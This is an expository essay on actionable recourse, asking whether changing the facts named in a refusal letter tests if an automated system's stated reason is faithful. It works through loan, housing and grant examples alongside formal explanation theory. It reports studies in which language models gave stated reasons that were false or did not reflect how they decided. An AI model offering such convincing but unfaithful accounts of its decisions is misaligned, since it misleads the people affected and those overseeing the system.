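# Actionable recourse as a test of whether an AI system's stated reasons are faithful

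## What a stated reason claims, and how recourse could test it

Lenders, employers and public agencies use software to accept or refuse applications, and they often give a reason for a refusal. The reason may come from a fixed list, a scoring formula or a large language model. Actionable recourse is a refused applicant's ability to get a different decision by changing something within their power. A stated reason seems to identify such a change, so the applicant could test the reason by making the change, applying again and seeing whether the decision is different. Researchers disagree about how much this test can reveal about why the original decision was made.

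Suppose an applicant who earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,500 a month on existing debts asks for a car loan. The lender's system refuses, and the letter gives the reason as "your debts are too high for your income". Real letters use nearly the same words. The sample refusal forms in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, include the tick-box reason "Excessive obligations in relation to income".

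A reader may take the sentence to mean only that half of this applicant's income goes to paying debts. A reader may also take it to mean that the debts contributed to the refusal, or that the lender would have agreed if the debts had been smaller.

Anyone with the file can check whether the fact is true, and sometimes it isn't. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had open language models choose between candidates with short written profiles and name what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific answers, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

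It is harder to tell whether the debts contributed to the refusal. The system might have refused because of the applicant's postcode, and the lender might be citing the debts because they are real and sound like a respectable reason. The sample forms come with a rule that the listed reasons must be the factors the lender actually used. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so an honest notice can list just "length of residence" and leave the applicant with no idea what to change.

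A factor can also help to produce a refusal without the decision depending on it. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debts take more than 40% of income, and also anyone with less than a year in their job, and this applicant fails both rules. The debts are a genuine reason for the refusal, but paying them off would not change it (philosophers call this overdetermination). A decision can also depend on a factor that contributed less than others. Suppose a scoring system approves at 600 points and the applicant has 580, having lost 150 points for an old default and 25 for debts. Clearing the debts would raise the score to 605 and secure the loan, even though the default lowered the score much more.

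### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, from its plausibility, how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. To illustrate the danger, the paper describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

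Jacovi and Goldberg also use a thought experiment to explain why people's reactions are a poor measure of faithfulness. In it, a system highlights the words supposedly behind each of its answers, but it picks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because anyone able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

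This is more pressing for language models because they are trained to write convincing prose. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) call a model's account of its own output a self-explanation. They argue that training on human writing and human feedback favours plausible self-explanations but does not guarantee faithful ones. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), gives another reason to doubt self-explanations, which is that a model produces them by the same process as its answers, without separate access to how that process ran.

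If readers cannot judge faithfulness and the model has no privileged access to its own workings, faithfulness has to be tested another way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one approach, which treats explanations as claims open to "stress tests". If an explanation marks certain words as important, a tester deletes them and checks whether the prediction changes. Changing an applicant's debts to test the stated reason for a loan refusal follows the same logic.

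### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

The claim in the applicant's letter that smaller debts would have brought approval is half of what lawyers and computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The idea entered the debate on automated decisions largely through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They were looking for explanations that companies could give under European data-protection law. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and says that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

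Their definition is more exact. A system returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. If those values had instead been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, "and all other variables had remained constant", the system would have returned p′. Many different changes could produce p′, and they prefer the smallest. To find it, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for the altered case x′ closest to the real case x for which the model's score, f(x′), reaches the desired value.

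Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance-exam score and race. The network's 941 weights would mean little to a student, but the counterfactuals were short. One student would have had an average predicted grade with an exam score of 34.0, and another would have needed to score 33.5 and be white. The second counterfactual is good evidence that the prediction depended on race, but it is useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

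Recourse adds the missing requirement, that the person can make the change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define it as a person's ability to obtain the outcome they want from a fixed model. For a person with features x and a model f that returns −1 for refusal and +1 for approval, they look for an action a that solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

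The set A(x) contains only the changes the person can make. For example, they can raise their income or gain a doctorate, but they can't lose a doctorate or change their age. A flipset is a list of changes from A(x), each of which would turn the refusal into an approval. In an invented example, a refused borrower could be approved by either going from five credit cards to three or cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

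Sometimes no such change exists. In data on 30,000 credit-card holders, Ustun and colleagues found that some scoring models left people with no way to win approval, and traced the problem to a feature recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted. A person denied because of that feature could receive a faithful reason and still have no recourse.

So a good explanation of a decision is different from a workable way to change it. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, separate the applicant's question "why was I rejected?" from "what can I do?" They show that the second needs more knowledge, since one change in a person's life can cause others. Ustun and colleagues write that the actions in a flipset do not reflect the principal reasons for the prediction. The car-loan applicant is an example, since clearing a 25-point debt penalty would win approval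 even with a 150-point default still on file.

Wachter and colleagues list three purposes for an explanation: to help a person understand a decision, to contest it, and to see what to change next time. Testing a stated reason by recourse means treating success at changing the result as evidence about why the original decision was made.

### The test in its simplest form

In outline, the recourse test goes like this:

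1. Take a refused case and note the reason that came with the refusal.
2. Pick out the fact or facts that the reason names.
3. Change those facts far enough that the reason no longer applies. Leave everything else alone, including what the person is asking for.
4. Submit the changed case to the same system.
5. Compare the two decisions. If the refusal has become an approval, the decision has flipped and the reason passes. If the system refuses again, the reason fails.

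For the car loan, the tester might cut the monthly debt payments from $1,500 to $900, or 30% of income, and resubmit the file.

Even this small example needs care. The letter gives no threshold, so if a tester cuts the payments only to $1,400 and is refused again, the cut may just have been too small. Leaving everything else alone is also harder in real life than on a form. Ustun and colleagues warn that a person who follows a flipset may still be refused after unknowingly changing another feature that matters, as our applicant might by emptying a savings account to pay off the debts. Finally, "the same system" assumes that the lender has not updated its model between the two applications. Karimi and colleagues note that advice about recourse commonly assumes that the world does not change.

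*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) scores explanations in this pass-or-fail way, using a closely related test that edits the explanation instead of the case. The experimenters alter a model's self-explanation so that it supports a different answer, give the altered version back as context in a fresh session, and ask the original question again. They mark the self-explanation faithful if the model switches to the intended answer and unfaithful if it doesn't.

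This approach is attractive because it requires little. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on outside facts, so a person can state one without examining the model's internals. A tester can also check it without that access, and only needs to be able to submit a case twice. The approach avoids the objection to human judges because nobody has to rule on whether the reasoning was good. Rastogi writes that a rejection for lack of some fact "carries its own test".

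One of Rastogi's cases shows the test working about as well as it can. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer which film's director died later, given short profiles of six candidate films. It chose one film, and its stated reason for ruling out another, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010. The sentence was false, but that did not matter because the stated reason was only that the profile lacked the information. Asked again, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. Two comparisons indicate that the switch was not a reaction to just any edit. The model kept its original choice when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length in the same place, and when Rastogi added the sentence about the death to the profile of a film the model had not mentioned.

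### Whose decision is the model explaining?

In Rastogi's experiment, the model that gave the reason had also made the choice. Often the two roles are separate. For example, a benefits agency may decide by fixed rules and use a language model only to write the letter. The recourse test looks the same from outside in both settings, but in the agency's case it tests whether the model accurately describes the agency's rules, rather than how the model itself made a decision.

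*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies the setting with fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars it from admission. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit. This explanation is correct, since the assets were over the limit and the asset rule did apply. But it fails the recourse test, because the home would still disqualify the family if it brought its assets under the limit and applied again.

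We know that a stated reason is correct only because the rules are written down and a computer can work out every reason for the refusal. Arunkumar V contrasts this with earlier work, which compared an explanation with the model that produced it. When an outside rule system makes the decision, a false reason means the language model misreported the rules, and someone can find the mistake by checking them. A pass means the letter names facts that, if changed, can reverse the decision. It doesn't show how the model that wrote the letter works internally, because that model didn't make the decision.

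When a model explains its own decision, there is no rulebook to consult. A second refusal could mean that the model made up the reason, or that it left out other grounds, as in the housing case. It could also be noise. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and that removing a comma can change its output. The same instability can turn a refusal into an approval for reasons unrelated to the debts.

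Even a failed recourse test may not settle whether a stated reason is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that faithfulness is easier to disprove than to prove, because a disproof needs only a suitable counterexample, while a proof would require checking an enormous range of inputs. But in the housing case, a second refusal counts against "your assets are too high" only if the sentence meant that assets were the only obstacle.

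A different objection applies to passes, which may not show that a stated reason is faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests based on editing a model's input and observing its output measure self-consistency, or whether the model's outputs agree with one another. They regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model could produce its answer and its explanation through different internal processes and the two could still match. Rastogi is similarly cautious about the film experiment, because the added sentence may have drawn attention to the rejected option or disrupted the model's processing in some other way. Whether the stated reason caused the original choice remains unknown.

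If the applicant pays down the debts and reapplies, we still need evidence on whether a second refusal would mean the stated reason was false, and whether an approval would mean it was true. The answers may differ between a model that explains its own decisions and a model that explains someone else's rules.

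## Theory: when acting on a true reason changes nothing

The public-housing case in the previous section showed that an applicant can fix a problem that a refusal letter correctly names and still be refused again. Whether acting on a true reason changes the outcome depends on what other reasons there were for the refusal and which facts those reasons share.

### Sufficient reasons and necessary factors

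We model the decision system as a function D that takes a list of facts about a case, such as income, debts and time in a job, and returns "approve" or "refuse". Let x be the applicant's actual facts, with D(x) = refuse. A set S of these facts guarantees the refusal if D(y) = refuse for every possible case y that matches x on the facts in S. S is a sufficient reason if it guarantees the refusal and no smaller part of it does.

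The same definition applies to approvals. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, describe a college that admits anyone who passed its entrance exam and also has high grades, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but lacks high grades. There are two sufficient reasons for admitting him: the exam plus the previous application, and the exam plus the work experience. Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision has at least one sufficient reason and note that some have a very large number.

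A fact is a necessary factor if changing it alone would change the decision. Greg's exam result is necessary because the college would reject him without it, but his work experience is not, because his previous application would still get him in. A fact is necessary exactly when it belongs to every sufficient reason. If any sufficient reason leaves it out, that reason still holds after the fact changes, so the decision stays the same.

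A decision can therefore have no necessary factors. If a refusal has two sufficient reasons with no fact in common, no fact is necessary to it. A tester who changed the facts one at a time, scoring 1 if the decision flipped and 0 otherwise, would give every fact a 0, including the ones that guaranteed the refusal.

Similarly, when a candidate wins an election 11–0, the votes decide the result even though no single vote was necessary. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, account for this by treating responsibility as a matter of degree, so each supporter is less responsible for an 11–0 win than for a 6–5 win. A recourse test doesn't measure these degrees because it only checks whether the decision changes.

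The public-housing case has this structure, since having excess assets and owning a suitable home are each sufficient reason to deny assistance. The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 5.618 Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, adjusts the $100,000 asset limit for inflation each year and does not bar a family for owning a home it is offering for sale. The Department of Housing and Urban Development will enforce compliance at most local housing agencies from January 1, 2027, according to its *Notice PIH 2026-15* (2026).

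Suppose a family has $130,000 in net assets and a suitable home. If it reduces its assets to $90,000, the rule still bars it because of the home. If it keeps the assets and puts the home up for sale, the rule still bars it because of the assets. The family would have to do both to satisfy the rule.

### The changes that can reverse a decision

A refusal stands as long as one sufficient reason remains intact, so to reverse it the applicant has to change at least one fact in every sufficient reason. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. It is minimal if removing any member would leave it sharing no member with at least one of those sets.

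The idea comes from fault-finding in machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, considers a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. When the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the circuit gets both digits of its answer wrong. Given the wiring and this output, gates X₁ and X₂ cannot both be working, and X₁, A₂ and O₁ cannot all be working. A diagnosis is a set of faulty gates that would account for the error, with no gate that could be left out, so it needs at least one gate from each group. The three diagnoses are X₁ alone, X₂ with A₂, and X₂ with O₁. Reiter proved that, in general, the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the groups that cannot all be working.

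Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) extended the result to machine learning in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. Their "Why?" explanations are sufficient reasons, and their "Why Not?" explanations are minimal sets of facts that can alter the prediction if changed. They proved that each kind consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other, so a full list of the sufficient reasons is enough to work out every minimal change, and vice versa. The theorem covers any model that could in principle be written in formal logic, but nobody can produce the full list for a large language model in practice.

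Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, give an example with a rejected college applicant who has a low SAT score and medium grades and has failed both the essay and the interview. There are two sufficient reasons:

- the SAT score, the grades and the interview
- the essay and the interview

The interview is in both, so passing it would be enough. The other minimal changes are changing the SAT score and the essay together, or the grades and the essay together. The theory identifies which facts to change, but the applicant still has to change them in the right way. For example, a passed essay would get the applicant in with high grades but not with low ones.

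The duality also means that people who act on a true reason and fail may still have made part of a change that would work. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a fact belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal change. The housing family that reduced its assets, for example, had completed half of the only change that works.

### When a stated reason gives recourse

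Arunkumar V uses this duality to predict when a correct explanation will lack recourse validity and so not help the person who receives it. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same.

G is the set of facts that define the request, such as the type of benefit, and Δ is the set of cited facts that are not in G. The remaining reasons are the sets left after removing the facts in G from every sufficient reason and then discarding any resulting set that contains a smaller one. If the request alone does not guarantee the refusal, an explanation has recourse validity if and only if Δ shares at least one fact with every remaining reason (Proposition 1).

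For the first half of the proof, suppose the cited facts include none of the facts in R, one of the remaining reasons. An applicant who changes only the cited facts leaves R unchanged and makes the same request as before. R and the request together guarantee the refusal, so no change to the cited facts can help.

Now suppose that the cited facts overlap every remaining reason, but no change to them works. Then the facts left alone, including the request, guarantee the refusal, so they contain a sufficient reason. Striking out the facts that define the request from that sufficient reason leaves a set that contains one of the remaining reasons. The applicant left every fact in this set alone, so the cited facts don't overlap that remaining reason, which contradicts the assumption. Some change to the cited facts must therefore work.

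Corollary 1 applies this to an explanation that cites exactly one remaining reason. Such an explanation gives recourse only if its reason overlaps every other one. Every such explanation fails when there are several reasons and no two share a fact, as in the housing case, but succeeds when all the reasons share a fact.

In an intermediate case, a landlord turns away anyone with at least two of three shortcomings (no references, no guarantor and no deposit), and an applicant has all three. Any two of them form a sufficient reason. Fixing one leaves two, so none is a necessary factor. But if the rejection letter names any two, the applicant has recourse, because fixing both leaves only one. Acting on a whole reason can therefore work even when every single fact has a necessity score of zero.

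Arunkumar V claims only to apply existing theory in a new way. In practice, the theory implies that checking whether a cited reason is correct may reveal little about whether it gives recourse. In tests with 20 language models, such checks were close to chance at spotting reasons that gave none.

### Two reasons that share a fact

The CFPB's sample refusal form lists the reason "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as well as the one about excessive obligations. Both depend on income. Suppose the car-loan lender applies one test for each reason. It refuses anyone whose existing debt payments exceed 40% of income, and anyone whose payments on the new loan would exceed 10% of income. Our applicant earns $3,000 a month, pays $1,500 a month on debts and wants a loan that would cost $400 a month. The debts take 50% of income and the new loan would take about 13%, so the applicant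 fails both tests.

Income is part of both sufficient reasons, combined with debts in one and with the size of the loan in the other. If income rises to $4,000, the debts take 37.5% of it and the new loan takes exactly 10%, so the lender approves.

A letter that cites only "excessive obligations in relation to income" therefore has recourse validity, because income is one of the cited facts. But many applicants would take the letter as advice to pay off debts, and cutting the debt payments to $900 would satisfy the first rule but not the second. Recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, and the applicant may well choose a different one. Arunkumar V therefore treats recourse validity as an upper limit on how often acting on an explanation succeeds.

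### Holding the request and unchangeable facts fixed

The applicant could also satisfy both rules by paying off some debts and asking for a smaller loan, but that means giving up the loan they wanted. The CFPB's sample forms treat this outcome as a counteroffer, in which the lender declines the requested terms and offers credit on different ones. If a test allowed changes to the request, a refusal letter could pass because it led applicants to ask for something else.

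Holding the request fixed changes which facts count as reasons. If the loan stays at $400 a month, an income of $3,000 guarantees refusal whatever the debts are. Income is then the only remaining reason, and no minimal change includes paying off debts.

Holding the request fixed can also separate reasons that would otherwise overlap. One of Arunkumar V's rule systems screens requests to run groups of software containers on shared servers. It rejects a group if any container asks for privileged access, unless the request is an update to an existing group. If two containers in a new group ask for privileged access, there are two sufficient reasons for the rejection, and both include the fact that the request is not an update. Changing the request to an update would remove both reasons, but it would not help a developer who needs a new group. With that fact held fixed, each reason is only that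 one container asks for privileged access, so the system still rejects the group if the developer corrects just one of them.

Some facts about a person must also stay fixed. A student who already has a bachelor's degree cannot get a Pell Grant, a US federal grant for undergraduates. The type of aid is fixed because it is what the student is asking for, and the degree is fixed because the student cannot give it back. That leaves nothing to change, so "You already have a degree" is a faithful reason with no recourse. In the formal version, the remaining reason is the empty set, which shares no facts with any explanation. Even a perfect explanation would fail, so Arunkumar V leaves the score undefined in such cases.

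Deciding which facts are unchangeable takes judgement. In the housing rules, Arunkumar V treats a lifetime sex-offender registration as unchangeable but a three-year bar after a drug-related eviction as changeable, because the bar expires. A different choice would change which refusals count as having recourse.

### What a pass or a failure can rule out

A stated reason can pass or fail the recourse test whether or not it is faithful. The examples below assume a system that always makes the same decision on the same facts.

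| | Faithful reason | Unfaithful reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | The lender's only ground for refusal is its debt limit, and the letter cites the debts. Paying them down wins approval. | A scoring system deducts 60 points for the applicant's postcode, leaving 580 when approval takes 600. The letter blames income and omits the postcode. A pay rise adds 30 points and wins approval. |
| **Fail** | The housing letter cites excess assets. The family reduces them, and the agency refuses again because of the home. | The lender refuses because of the postcode and never looks at debts, but the letter cites the debts. Paying them down changes nothing. |

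The pay-rise example is less clear-cut than the others. Income was a necessary factor, because a higher income alone would have changed the result. But the applicant would have scored 640 without the postcode deduction, so the letter leaves out the factor that lowered the score most.

By the argument behind Proposition 1, if a letter passes, the changed facts include at least one from every sufficient reason. The system therefore used at least one of the facts the letter cited. But the letter may still omit important facts or include irrelevant ones. For example, a letter that cites every changeable fact passes whenever recourse exists. Arunkumar V therefore also reports what share of the cited facts belong to some sufficient reason.

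A failure is harder to interpret. If the tester has tried every possible value of the cited facts, a failure shows that some sufficient reason contains none of them. The applicant sees the same result whether the cited facts make up another sufficient reason, as in the housing case, or played no part, as in the case of the ignored debts.

The definition of a sufficient reason suggests telling the two cases apart by keeping the cited facts and changing the others. If the housing family gives up its home and keeps its assets, it is still refused, as expected if the assets were a sufficient reason. If the loan applicant keeps the debts and changes the postcode, the lender approves, so the debts did not guarantee the refusal. With written rules, a computer can check every combination of the other facts. When a language model explains its own decision, a tester can try only a sample of them and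 would miss a sufficient reason that never came up in the sample.

When a letter cites several reasons, the tester also needs to change them all together. Suppose the housing letter names both the assets and the home. A tester who only changes them one at a time will see two refusals and may mark a complete and correct explanation as having failed twice. Changing both together shows that acting on the stated reasons reverses the refusal.

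Testing the facts only together would also be a mistake, because irrelevant facts could slip through and because changing two relevant facts at once can leave the decision unchanged. Darwiche and Hirth describe a rule under which changing any one of three facts reverses the decision, but changing a certain two of them together does not. For example, a lender might refuse anyone whose marital status on the form differs from the one in tax records. Switching either entry makes them match, but switching both leaves them mismatched. The safest course is to test the cited facts separately and in every combination, which takes 15 resubmissions for four yes-or-no facts.

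## Theory: changing a recorded input and changing one's circumstances

A tester can raise the salary on a loan application without changing anything else. When an applicant actually gets a higher salary, other entries on the application usually change too. The lender may therefore refuse the edited application but approve the applicant whose salary actually rose, or the reverse.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of an applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the bank balance and approves anyone who reaches 225,000. This applicant's total is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 too low. Either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 on the form would be enough for approval.

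But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and the applicant just qualifies. A tester who enters the new salary and leaves the balance at $25,000 gets only 210,000, and the lender refuses.

Suppose the refusal letter had said "salary too low". The tester's edit failed only because it was too small, since a salary of $100,000 would have passed. The applicant's real success is also doubtful evidence about whether the stated reason was faithful, because 15,000 of the 25,000 extra points came from savings, which the letter never mentioned.

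The opposite error is also possible. In a second example, a farming team wants a model to predict a higher rice yield, and a counterfactual explanation recommends a field at a higher altitude. Every 100 metres of height lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which also affects the yield. Moving the field may therefore not change the prediction, even though editing the recorded altitude alone does.

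Karimi and colleagues describe such links with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each fact depends on the others. When someone acts on a fact, its new value replaces its equation, and the remaining equations update everything that depends on it. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a fact generally produces the same case as editing it only if no other fact in the file depends on it. In the loan example, the bank balance meets this condition but the salary does not.

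Ignoring these links can also make advice needlessly hard to follow. For 50 people whom a model had marked as credit risks, Karimi and colleagues compared advice taken straight from counterfactuals with the easiest action once they allowed for knock-on effects. The first kind demanded 39% more effort on average under one type of model and 65% more under another. One man of 32 would have had to wait six years, when he could have waited one year and borrowed $800 less. (The smaller loan changes his request, so Arunkumar V's definition of recourse validity would not allow it.)

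Editing the file is therefore a better test of a reason than acting in the world, which is better suited to testing advice. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual describes only how the decision-maker would respond, so stating one requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the applicant's life. A real reapplication tests the lender's model and the applicant's circumstances together, so either could explain a surprising result.

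### Assumptions behind the advice

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind explanations that pick out a few features of a case. Each assumption affects what a recourse test can show.

A change in a feature does not always correspond to a clear action. An applicant who needs a higher income might change jobs, which resets their length of employment, or wait for a raise, which lengthens it. If the lender's model counts both features, it may reject an applicant who reached the income target by changing jobs and approve one who stayed and fell short of it. A real reapplication tests all of these changes at once. Editing the form can isolate income, but the edited form may describe a situation that the applicant cannot reach.

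Explanation methods also assume that unlike features can be compared using only the model's training data. To decide whether income or length of employment is closer to the required level, a method has to put dollars and years on one scale. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different reasons, and both reasons could pass the test. Passing therefore can't show that a lender chose the more important reason.

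The third assumption is that no other change in the applicant's life affects the new decision. Ustun and colleagues warn that applicants may unknowingly change another feature. Someone who makes every change listed in the letter but also changes jobs, for instance, might be refused again because of the new job. An observer who sees only the second refusal might wrongly conclude that the letter was false.

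Finally, the advice assumes that the lender won't retrain its model before the applicant returns, that raising a favourable value always improves the applicant's chances, and that the only outcomes are approval and refusal. But a model might give higher scores to people with two to four years in a job than to people with five or more. A tester who checked "length of employment" by entering ten years would then see a refusal even if the applicant's short time in the job was the obstacle, so the tester needs to try several values. A lender might also approve the changed application at an interest rate the applicant would not accept, so the tester should fix the rate in advance as part of the request.

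### Refusals that no permitted action can reverse

Before blaming an explanation for a failed test, the auditor should check whether anything the person could do would have changed the decision. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) calls this check recourse verification. The auditor first writes down what people can change and what follows from each change. For example, someone who gains two years of account history also gets two years older. A program then lists every case the person could reach under these rules and runs the model on each one.

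If the model approves any reachable case, the person has recourse. If it refuses every case on a complete list, the program certifies that no permitted action can help. If it refuses every case on an incomplete list, the program gives no verdict.

Their smallest example is an invented lender that asks only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are at least 60. The most accurate model for its 150 past customers refuses anyone who answers yes to both. Nobody can undo a previous application or become younger, so the 42 people in this group can never be approved, although 15 of them would repay.

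Kothari and colleagues ran the check on three public credit datasets with three types of model. The share of refused people with no recourse ranged from 0.2% to 31.3%. On home-equity loan data, two models of about equal accuracy left 22.3% and 31.3% of refused people without recourse, so a lender could have helped many applicants by choosing the first.

Kothari and colleagues also tested two programs that recommend changes, Ustun and colleagues' program and DiCE. Depending on the data and the model, the programs gave between 2.2% and 57.7% of refused people advice that broke the rules about what people can do. The programs broke rules that link several features. When Kothari and colleagues enforced only simple rules, such as that some values can only rise, about 99% of the people refused by one home-equity model seemed to have recourse, but under the full rules 22.2% had none.

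A tester can make the same mistake in a recourse test by changing a file to a combination of values that no applicant could reach. If the decision changes, that is still evidence about the model, but it does not show that the applicant had recourse.

The method requires features with discrete values, such as whole numbers or categories, and it requires that changing one feature has certain effects on the others. The audits' rules excluded only changes that are impossible for everyone, so a finding of "no recourse" is firmer than a finding that recourse exists. If a language model reads free text, a tester could not list every application that a person might write, so a search could find an approval but could not prove that none exists.

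### How often changing a named feature helps

US rules leave lenders some freedom in how they select the reasons for a refusal. Barocas and colleagues note that the official commentary suggests looking for the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. Neither method determines what would have changed the decision.

Lenders that use machine learning often use feature attribution to select reasons. It scores each feature by its contribution to the result, and the features with the highest scores go into the letter. Two common methods are SHAP, which treats the features as players in a team game and divides the prediction among them, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on inputs similar to the applicant's.

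Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often changing one of these features would help. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of permitted changes to it that lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approve | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) ).

Here x is the applicant's case, f is the model, and Aⱼ(x) contains the possible changes to feature j together with their knock-on effects. In an invented example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't choose to change it.

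Using a simple model of the home-equity data, Cheon and colleagues found that 41.0% of refused people could win approval by changing one feature. Another 36.8% had to change at least two together, and 22.2% had no recourse. In 77.3% of refusals, none of SHAP's top four features could reverse the decision on its own, and for LIME the figure was 92.7%.

These failure rates include people whom no single change could help. Among the 41.0% whom a single change could help, SHAP explanations included at least one workable feature for about 55% and LIME explanations for about 18%. When Cheon and colleagues removed features that nobody can change, the share of all refusals for which SHAP explanations included at least one workable feature rose from 22.7% to 29.7%.

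As in the public-housing case, a correct reason can still score zero, because the scores measure whether one change would help. They are weak evidence of why the model refused.

Cheon and colleagues propose naming only features with positive scores. Every named feature would then offer some route to approval, but 59% of the people refused by the home-equity model would get no list. Cheon and colleagues would warn people who need several changes at once, and report cases without recourse to developers or regulators. Barocas and colleagues caution that when reasons are selected this way, a letter about the easiest things to change could conceal that a decision depended mostly on race.

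Even a responsive feature can mislead if the letter doesn't say how to change it. In a second experiment, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66%, reject them at 55%, and approve them again below about 50%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and could get the loan only by earning at least $581 less. Barocas and colleagues had thought a real credit model was unlikely to learn, or be allowed to learn, to reward lower pay. Cheon and colleagues' model was trained on public data and didn't come from a lender, but it shows that ordinary training can produce such a rule.

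### Two impossibility results

Two theorems show that some of the problems would remain even with better attribution methods.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat an explanation as an arrow that shows a person which way to move. They want the arrow to be both recourse sensitive and robust. Recourse sensitive means that if a person can gain enough by moving to some place within a distance δ, the arrow points towards such a place. Robust means that the arrow changes continuously, so nearly identical people get nearly identical arrows.

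The theorem assumes that a person's gain depends only on the model's output before and after the move. It also assumes that a sufficient gain is possible but not automatic, and that there is a line of permitted positions longer than δ. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method has both properties.

A model with one feature, f(x) = x², illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move at most 2 units. Anyone at x ≤ 0.75 can succeed by moving left, and anyone at x ≥ −0.75 can succeed by moving right. Only moving left works below −0.75, so the arrow must be negative there, and only moving right works above 0.75, so it must be positive there. A continuous arrow must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though everyone there has recourse.

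Some models allow both recourse and robustness, including linear models when people only want to get into the approved group. Where the two conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, or offer people several directions instead of one. For a recourse test, this means that two nearly identical applicants can receive opposite advice and both succeed by following it, so inconsistent letters are not enough to show that one of them is wrong. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

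Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can tell from an attribution how the model would respond to a change. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the attributions it gives an applicant's features add up to the difference between that applicant's score and the average score in a comparison group, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model.

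Suppose a model scores applicants on monthly income alone. An applicant earning $3,000 scores 580, and the baseline, a person earning $6,000, scores 640. By completeness, the attribution for income is 580 − 640 = −60, whether the score rises steadily between the two incomes or falls just above $3,000 before climbing to 640. But a small raise helps the applicant in the first case and hurts them in the second.

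The general proof works the same way. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to change its behaviour in that outer region, as neural networks are. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both. Raising a feature can therefore help under one model and hurt under another, even though both models have the same attribution.

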